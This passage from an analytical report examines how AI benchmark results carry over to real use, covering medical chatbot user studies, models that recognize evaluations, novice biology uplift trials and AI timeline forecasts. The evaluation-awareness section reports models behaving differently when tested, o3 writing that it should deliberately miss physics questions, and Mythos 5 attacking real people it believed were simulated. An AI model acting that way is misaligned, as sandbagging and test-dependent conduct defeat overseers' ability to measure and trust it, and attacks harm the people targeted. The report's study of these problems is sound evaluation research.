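| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. More was lost afterwards, because when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants left it out of their answers about half the time. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%, so participants were barely able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

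Command R+ was the weakest of the three models when tested alone but mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversations with participants, though the margins of error overlap. Scores on corresponding questions from medical licensing exams were largely uncorrelated with the results from participants. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated users, a cheap way to make a benchmark more realistic. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted those of real users.

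These chatbots are now several generations old, and the participants were pretending to be ill. A newer model may ask better questions, and a person who is actually ill can answer them in more detail, so the size of the loss may be quite different today. Only another study with users could show whether it is, because the tests without users didn't reveal the loss.

Experts can also fail to make good use of a model's knowledge. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. In other work, people improve the results considerably. Many of the long tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed help from a researcher, as described earlier, and an agent tested alone might have failed them. A model with a user can therefore do better or worse than the same model tested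 alone.

### Models that recognize tests

Some models can detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a test that copies the target's tasks exactly can give the wrong result.

Let T be whether the model is in a test, R whether it recognizes that it is in one, and Y its behavior. The causal graph is T → R → Y. T acts as a selection node because it separates the source from the target. The source study contains only tests and the target contains none, so they don't overlap on T, and reweighting by task length or subject doesn't change that.

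Evaluators could get around this if they knew in which runs the model had recognized the test. If T affects behavior only through R, then

P*(y) = Σ_r P(y|r) P*(r)

where P*(r) is how often the model thinks it is in a test when it is deployed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the 150 runs in which it recognizes the test and in 20% of the 50 in which it doesn't. The average over all 200 runs is 6.5%. If the model never takes real work for a test, the estimate for deployment is 20%.

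This depends on reliably measuring whether the model recognized the test. Evaluators usually look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines models that recognize a test without writing that they do. If the model had silently recognized the test in half of the 50 remaining runs and misbehaved in 2% of those, its rate in the other half would be 38%, which would be the correct estimate for deployment.

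The unrecognized runs also have to resemble the others. A model may fail to recognize a test mainly in dull scenarios that offer little reason to misbehave. Holding R fixed then opens the path T → R ← scenario → Y, as unmeasured skill did in the coding example. Recording the type of scenario would close the path, provided each type includes some unrecognized runs.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias a result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. Recognition can also affect measures of ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

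The AISI investigation ran into this problem when it compared versions. Anthropic's newer models attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognize that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore conclude that they can't confidently attribute the decline to better alignment, that is, to the models more reliably acting as intended. The models' stated reasons offer some support for a real improvement. When the newer models held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. But a model might also write that an attack would be harmful or outside the task because it recognized the test.

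Other research suggests that recognizing a test may matter less than this implies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Experiments that directly altered models' internal representations of being tested did change their behavior, but the size and direction of the change differed between models, so an evaluator can't apply a correction from one model to another.

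Models can also mistake reality for a test. In the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behavior just because a model said it believed the situation was simulated. In the formula, P*(r) isn't zero for such a model, so its behavior in tests it recognizes as tests is also relevant to deployment.

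More realistic tests can help by producing more runs in which the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. AISI built an environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested much less often there than in the standard version of the same tool. Models may still recognize a test without saying so.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to switch recognition off, which in the graph means setting R directly and cutting the arrow from T. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues in which a model trained to behave differently in tests behaved as it did with real users once the researchers adjusted its internal activations. They had trained the difference into the model themselves, so they knew what behavior to look for. With an ordinary model, evaluators would have to compare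 the adjusted test results with records of real use to find out whether the adjustment worked.

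## From written biology tests to laboratory work

In the medical experiment, much of the chatbots' knowledge never reached their users' answers. In laboratory biology, users also have to carry out the advice by hand. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Results like this raised concerns that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Two studies published in 2026 tested novices using models from mid-2025. One found large gains on computer-based tasks, and the other found no clear gain in a laboratory.

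### The two studies

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight biology benchmarks. Participants had an hour and a half for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Ten people without a science background each answered many written questions, alternating between internet only and AI access. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did a single coding task under one of the two conditions.

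In the study, novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The study reports that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) with and without AI. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, novices' average score was 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, compared with 31% for experts without AI.

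*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, which was run by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks used safe stand-ins to model the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

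The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with AI managed this, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
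| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a model to all five tasks together, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimate that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Its estimate for the core workflow is 1.32, even though fewer people completed it with AI than without, because the model also uses data from the other tasks.

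The two headline figures are not directly comparable, because 4.16 is an odds ratio and 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. At a baseline of 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 means a success rate about 3.6 times as high (range 2.4 to 5.3), so the two studies' ranges overlap slightly. A rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent puts the effect on computer tasks at 2.5 times the effect in the laboratory, but anything from 1.2 to 5.3 times fits the data. The gap is probably real, but it may be much smaller than comparing "fourfold" with "no significant difference" suggests.

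### What the laboratory trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core workflow. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, a trial would need nearly 900 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from a baseline of 6.6%.

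Intermediate progress gives a little more evidence that AI helped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

People who got further might have finished with more time, or AI may help people through the easier steps and leave them stuck at the same hard one. The cloning results fit the second explanation. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct materials at similar rates, because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

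The results for single tasks are also hard to interpret, because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. The AI group's higher success rate at virus production may be partly due to more of its members getting to try it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends letting participants attempt each part of a procedure even if they failed the part before, which would avoid this problem.

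### Possible reasons for the gap

Both studies used similar models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models probably aren't the main reason for the gap. The most obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. But even participants without AI did better than expected at cell culture, which experts had thought would be hard for novices without a mentor, and those with AI did better still. Participants struggled more with cloning, where the models' advice was often wrong.

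The laboratory work also took much longer, at 156 hours compared with an hour and a half for most of the computer questions. But length alone can increase the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. Suppose three tasks each have a 40% success rate without AI and 56.8% with it, a ratio of 1.42. If success on each task is independent of success on the others, 6.4% of people complete all three without AI and 18.3% with it, a ratio of 2.9. Longer work lowers the ratio only if something else also happens, such as AI failing to help with one essential task or its errors accumulating.

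Scoring also differs. Test-takers get credit for a correct answer on a computer test, but participants who completed only two of the three tasks in the core workflow got none. When Hong and colleagues counted intermediate milestones instead, the ratios for four tasks ranged from 0.99 to 1.97.

Users may also have differed in how well they could draw out the models' knowledge. Some participants in the computer study had experience testing or prompting language models. Even so, they scored 25.3% with AI on a molecular biology test, while the models alone scored 49.2%. Active Site's participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image to it. However, heavier use of AI didn't predict success at cell culture, so more prompting alone would probably not have been enough.

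Finally, the internet-only groups had very different amounts of time to search. Someone with eight weeks is much more likely to find the right source than someone with 90 minutes, which could matter a lot. In one computer task, all participants received the scientific paper on which the task was based, and those without AI scored 58.2%, while those with AI scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed much of AI's advantage. This result is less reliable than those for the other tasks, because the instructions accidentally left out a required section.

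Any mixture of these differences could explain the gap. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, the comparison gives

log(3.6 / 1.42) = hands-on skill + length + outcome + user ability + comparison group

This is one equation with five unknowns. Adding participants to either study would make the estimate of the left side more precise but wouldn't separate the terms on the right. The equation is also a simplification, because the differences can interact. For example, a user's ability to question bad advice may matter more in a long project.

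A better design would change one factor at a time. Researchers could give a third group of novices correct written instructions from an expert. If this group did no better than the AI group, the likely obstacle would be hands-on skill. If it did much better, the obstacle would be the AI's advice or the participants' ability to get that advice.

Written studies also disagree with each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants and an exercise by the research organization RAND. Both tested earlier models and found no significant gain over the internet alone. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Chan and colleagues warn against directly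 comparing estimates from such different studies, and recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

### A pilot with ten participants

*Measuring skill-based uplift* reports a much smaller laboratory trial run by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had the internet alone.

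On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI completed the work, compared with one of the five without. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in AI's favor about a quarter of the time. Participants who failed could try again after brief guidance from an expert, which raised the totals to four with AI and three without. A final laboratory test confirmed the protein for three participants with AI and two without. The success rate with AI was therefore 3, 1.33 or 1.5 times the rate without it, depending on which outcome counts as success.

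The pilot is more useful for showing how people went wrong. In preliminary sessions, an earlier version of the AI that could see and speak often told participants to press a red button on equipment that had none. This kind of error might never show up in a written test, but it can stop a novice who doesn't know the machine.

The pilot's report argues that studies of this kind should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. That makes sense for designing safeguards, but a description of ten people can't replace an estimate of how often AI helps people succeed where they would otherwise fail. The report also recommends tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that uplift is easier to detect. The risk is that hardly anyone can finish such tasks with AI either, as happened with the core workflow in the Active Site trial.

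### Ratios, odds and differences

Even if the laboratory estimate were exact, applying it to people with a different chance of success would require choosing how to measure the effect. Suppose AI raises a success rate from 10% to 14.2%. That increase can be expressed as a ratio of 1.42, an odds ratio of (0.142/0.858) / (0.1/0.9) = 1.49, or a difference of 4.2 percentage points. The three measures give different predictions for groups whose success rate without AI is not 10%.

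| Success rate without AI | With AI, if the ratio is constant | With AI, if the odds ratio is constant | With AI, if the difference is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 50% | 71% | 60% | 54.2% |
| 80% | 114% (impossible) | 86% | 84.2% |

The choice between assuming a constant ratio and a constant odds ratio hardly matters for people who would rarely succeed without AI. For a group that would succeed half the time without it, a constant ratio gives a 71% success rate with AI, while a constant odds ratio gives about 60%. If AI has any effect, at least two of the three measures must change with baseline skill, which makes baseline skill an effect modifier on those scales.

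The Active Site results show the same problem. AI helped most with RNA measurement by the ratio of success rates (1.58), but most with cell culture by odds ratio (1.79, compared with 1.65 for RNA measurement). The ratio of success rates for pipetting couldn't have exceeded 1.29, because 77.6% of participants succeeded without AI. Hong and colleagues' pooled model works with odds and converts the result to a ratio of success rates. Its estimate of 1.42 therefore applies to tasks about as hard for novices as those in the trial, and an analyst shouldn't multiply an expert's success rate by it.

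Knowing how AI helps would make it easier to choose a scale. For example, if AI rescues a fixed share of the people who would otherwise fail, a rise in the success rate from 10% to 14.2% means it rescues 4.2 of every 90. The same share would raise the success rate of a group with a 50% baseline to only 52.3%. Researchers could test assumptions like this by running the same trial with people of different skill levels.

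### People no trial can recruit

Would-be attackers are the people whose uplift matters most for security, but no one can recruit a sample of them. Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates. *Measuring skill-based uplift* describes a truly representative sample as probably impossible.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. These are good candidates for effect modifiers, but they don't make it possible to reweight trial results to match real attackers. Nobody knows how attackers are distributed across the attributes, and there is almost no overlap between attackers and trial participants. Everyone in the Active Site trial was a novice who worked alone for eight weeks in a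 laboratory that someone else had paid for and equipped. The trial's results can't show how AI would affect a trained team with two years and its own budget.

Some differences suggest that the trial underestimates the uplift for attackers. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Among the participants, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to the effect of AI, but the range of experience was narrow and the sample was small. Attackers could also practice with AI for much longer than the trial's four hours.

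Other differences suggest that the trial overestimates real-world uplift. Participants in both groups couldn't email anyone or post questions online, so the internet-only group had less human help than a real person without AI could get. The trial's models ran without the safety filters that public products may have. States and well-funded groups may gain less in relative terms, because they can already do much of the work. Chan and colleagues add that even a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms for such groups.

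Motivation and time could raise or lower the estimate. A determined attacker would keep trying and learn to use AI better, but would also learn more without it. In the pilot, the ratio fell from 3 to 1.33 once people had a second attempt and some expert help. Part of AI's benefit in the Active Site trial was that more people started the tasks, and this benefit may matter little to someone who would have started anyway. If AI mainly saves time, its effect on eventual success could be small for a patient attacker and large for one with a deadline.

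Teamwork can shrink the ratio between success rates with and without AI while increasing the absolute gain. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of success without AI and 7.1% with it. If ten people try independently and the group needs only one success, its chance rises from 40% to 52% with AI. The ratio is 1.42 for one person and 1.3 for the group, while the absolute gain is about 2 percentage points for one person and 12 for the group. A real team would also divide the work by skill, so one person could handle the AI and another the equipment. Chan and colleagues expect organized groups to turn information into practical ability more easily than lone actors do.

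The trial also supplied the materials and equipment, and it simplified some of the tasks. This helped both groups, so the completion rates are probably higher than they would be in a real project that starts from nothing. The effect on uplift is less clear, since AI may help more or less with finding materials than with using them.

Forecasters also allowed for these differences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. This is a judgment about what the world would be like if a repeat found that result, and the trial's data can't confirm it.

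### From mid-2025 models to late-2026 models

The models in both studies are now more than a year old. How much a newer model would change the laboratory result depends on whether participants failed because of bad advice or their own technique. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem. This reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts, by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

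Better advice on a single task could greatly increase the share of people who finish the core workflow. Of the 12 people with AI who completed the cloning task, four also completed the other two core tasks. Suppose a newer model raised the success rate for cloning from 15.6% to 40%, and a third of those who completed it still completed the other two. About 13% of the AI group would then finish the core workflow, twice the rate of the internet-only group. But if most people failed at cloning because of poor technique, correct advice would change little. The transcripts show what the models recommended, but not what would have happened if the recommendations had been right.

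Newer benchmarks also leave this question open. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, describes 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI lists areas where models still fall short. Tests like this cover some of the steps that went wrong in the trial, such as reading an ambiguous result, but they don't involve novices or physical work.

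Some evidence suggests that the difference between computer and laboratory work has persisted with newer models. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. These researchers are trained scientists doing their own research, so a small effect for them doesn't rule out a larger one for novices.

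The most recent trial with novices tested written plans, not laboratory work. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection had participants plan a hypothetical virus project with help from either its new Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model. Participants with Beam produced fewer submissions that scored above zero than those with Kimi K3, and their best score was lower. The sample was small and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

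The comparison was also with another AI model, Kimi K3, instead of the internet. It can help show whether releasing Beam would add to what people can already get from Kimi K3, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Two developers could each show that their model adds nothing to the other's, even if both models give novices substantial uplift over a search engine. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models, but the trials are at an early stage.

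## Effects on AI forecasts

Many forecasts extend a benchmark trend until it reaches some important level, such as the ability to do a month of programming. If AI does worse in real work than on the benchmark, it reaches that level later in real work. How much later depends on the size of the gap and whether the gap changes.

### Gaps in level

Let B be today's capability on the benchmark, for example a time horizon in hours, and let it double every d months. It reaches a required level H after

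t = d × log₂(H/B)

If real-world capability is always k times lower, it starts from B/k and reaches H after

t = d × log₂(kH/B) = d × log₂(H/B) + d × log₂(k)

The last term is the delay, which is the time needed for log₂(k) extra doublings. It doesn't depend on how far away the required level is.

| Gap (k) | Delay if capability doubles every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
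| 2 | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| 50 | 23 months | 34 months | 45 months |

At a doubling time of six months, even a fiftyfold gap between test and real-world capability adds less than three years to a forecast. Someone who expects fast exponential progress can therefore accept most criticisms of a benchmark's realism and change their forecast only a little.

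Forecasters also have to measure the gap at the capability level the forecast requires, not on today's tasks. METR found that newcomers took 5–18 times as long as maintainers on short issues. At a six-month doubling time, that ratio would mean a delay of 14–25 months. If the ratio is only 2 for projects that take a month, the delay for those projects is six months.

### Gaps in growth

A difference in growth rates does more damage to long-range forecasts. Suppose a benchmark and real-world capability start out equal, but the first doubles every six months and the second every eight. Six doublings take 36 months on the benchmark and 48 in real work, a delay of 12 months. Twelve doublings would mean a delay of 24 months. In general, if real-world capability doubles every d′ months and the benchmark is n doublings away from the required level, the delay is

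n × (d′ − d) + d′ × log₂(k)

With six doublings remaining and a tenfold gap at the start, the delay is 12 + 27 = 39 months, nearly twice the 20 months that the tenfold gap alone would cause.

Even the rate of progress on the benchmark is uncertain. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Six doublings would take 41 months at the slowest rate and 27 at the fastest.

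Growth also differs between kinds of task. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year, AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It also put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%. These forecasts are compatible only if success on easily checked tasks carries over poorly to the rest of AI research and development.

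### How the AI Futures Project turns time horizons into dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes the most detailed model of this kind. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model related METR's time horizons to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The forecaster then chose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model projected the growth of effective compute, including the speedup from AI's own contribution to research, and estimated when it would reach the level for that horizon.

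The second step contains the main transfer assumption. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and automatically graded, while the milestone covers everything a company's engineers do. The required horizon has to be long enough to make up for that difference, but nobody has data on how long that is. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered the required horizon at 80% success from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. He also cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. These and other changes moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

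In a simplified calculation, the faster doubling matters more than the lower requirement. Suppose the current 80% horizon is two hours and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching the old requirement of three years takes 11.6 doublings, or 64 months at the old rate. Reaching the new requirement of one year takes ten doublings, or 40 months at the new rate. About 17 of the 24 months saved come from the faster doubling, and six or seven from the lower requirement.

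The model also lets each doubling take less or more time than the one before. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% more time, ten doublings take 64 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures model because changing this one setting, out of 33 parameters, could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and forecasts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

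### Replacing the horizon with uplift

By August, the group had come to share some of these doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and one, their favorite, on coding uplift. They measure uplift as a speed ratio, so 2 means twice as fast and 1 means no effect.

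The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
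|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | June 2029 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |

These alternatives are plausible. An uplift of 1.2 is the higher of the two estimates from METR's second developer trial, 4 is the geometric mean from an Anthropic staff survey, and 32 is the uplift required in the group's full model. The dates differ by less than two years, compared with two decades for the time-horizon method, because only a few doublings separate current uplift from the required level.

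But the transfer problem remains, now in the estimate of the current level rather than the required one. That estimate rests on staff surveys and on a trial whose participants withheld tasks. Anthropic's surveys imply that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months for uplift minus 1. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because one of the models was unusually good for its date, and argued that a bias in the surveys wouldn't matter much unless it was growing. That is true if staff exaggerate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor, but exaggerating the whole speed ratio by a constant factor would distort the growth rate. If that factor were 1.2, for example, the true rise would be from 1.04 to 3.33, and the doubling time before the group's adjustment would be 1.2 months instead of two.

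Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, but he chose the uncertain inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. The forecasters also disagreed with each other, with median dates of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland put a 10% chance on a date after October 2070.

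### The November update

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed all of their forecasts. The assessment reported a twofold acceleration in progress, about 80% of it attributed to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8 = 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

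The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The group kept only the model's simulated futures in which AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 in November 2026, and the median arrival date in those futures is February 2027. Also requiring a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026 gives a later date, and simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

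Discarding futures that don't match the evidence is a standard way to update a model. But when over 96% of the futures fail to match, the model itself may be wrong, and in that case the remaining futures are unreliable too. The group's update lists possible reasons for the model's failure but reaches no strong conclusion about them.

The measurement is also uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lorica notes that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, as before, would put AI's contribution at 1.3 times for the 1.4 estimate and 1.2 to 2.4 times for the full range. At the bottom of that range, AI would have contributed no more in November than the group assumed for May.

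Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks AI's contribution was smaller than METR estimated. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt would predict 1.24 times the usual progress with no change in uplift. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power, so uplift and faster growth in computing power for experiments would tend to occur together.

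Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic's staff polls, in which reported uplift reached 12x in October. Under the assumptions of Greenblatt's model, a true uplift of even 7x would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up the best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, and the median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3x.

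This comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI's baseline was an older model rather than no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the newer AI would make them 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95 times as fast as they would be without AI. That is still far below 7, so Tadepalli's doubts about the polls seem justified, but 1.3 probably underestimates total uplift.

### From task savings to national productivity

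Economists face the same transfer problem when they scale up from single tasks to a whole country. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average cost saving on that work. Acemoglu took about 20% of US work as exposed to AI and assumed that companies could profitably automate 23% of that within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all work. Two experiments with AI writing and customer-service tools suggested a labor saving of 27%, or 14.4% of total costs once other costs were included. The product is

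0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66%

over ten years. This is a gain in total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. Acemoglu lowered it to 0.53% because later tasks would be harder for AI than those in the experiments.

Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations in 2025, described earlier, was 1.8% a year for labor productivity. Acemoglu's estimate uses a different measure of productivity, but the labor inputs can be compared. Anthropic's calculation covers about 11% of work, 2.4 times Acemoglu's share. It also assumes that AI makes people five times as fast at that work, while a 27% saving makes them 1.37 times as fast. Anthropic's formula uses the logarithm of the speedup, so this second difference is a factor of ln 5 / ln 1.37 = 5.1. With a 27% saving, the formula would give about 0.35% a year.

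The saving per task therefore accounts for most of the difference. Acemoglu took his estimate from experiments on tasks that researchers chose, using AI tools that are now several generations old, so it is probably too low for today's systems. Anthropic took its estimate from tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, so it is probably too high for that kind of work as a whole. The estimate of the share of work affected also relies on a transfer, because Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision, which has different costs from language models.

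Neither calculation allows for AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, which is central to the forecasts of very fast change.

### What limits the impact of AI

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to speed up soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had previously expected matching experts in every field to take most of a decade, and changed his mind largely because of AI's success with well-defined mathematical problems. He argues that these skills matter even more in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, while AI companies mainly want training methods that work, which experiments can test. He also notes that Anthropic estimates Claude led over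 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They also expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will.

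Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example of such a limit, since AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials eight. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, and even instant discovery would leave eight. Further doublings don't remove a bottleneck like this, as they would a gap in capability. The researchers want to study how to shorten the trials themselves, for example with more testing by computer simulation.

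The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since one mostly forecasts what AI will be able to do and the other mostly forecasts when society will change. Both could be right about medicine, but they do disagree about whether success on well-defined problems is enough to automate AI research. The rejected papers are evidence against general research ability, but Patel's argument requires only agents that find better training methods, even if they can't write good papers. However, Patel's evidence from METR also comes from well-defined tasks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

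The step from AI research to every other field has even less support. Tadepalli notes that many skeptics expect progress to stall there for lack of data from fields outside AI research, and that METR's report has no evidence on it. Even people who disagree about dates can agree that the risk is serious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at better than 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%.

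### How earlier forecasts turned out, and what would settle the dispute

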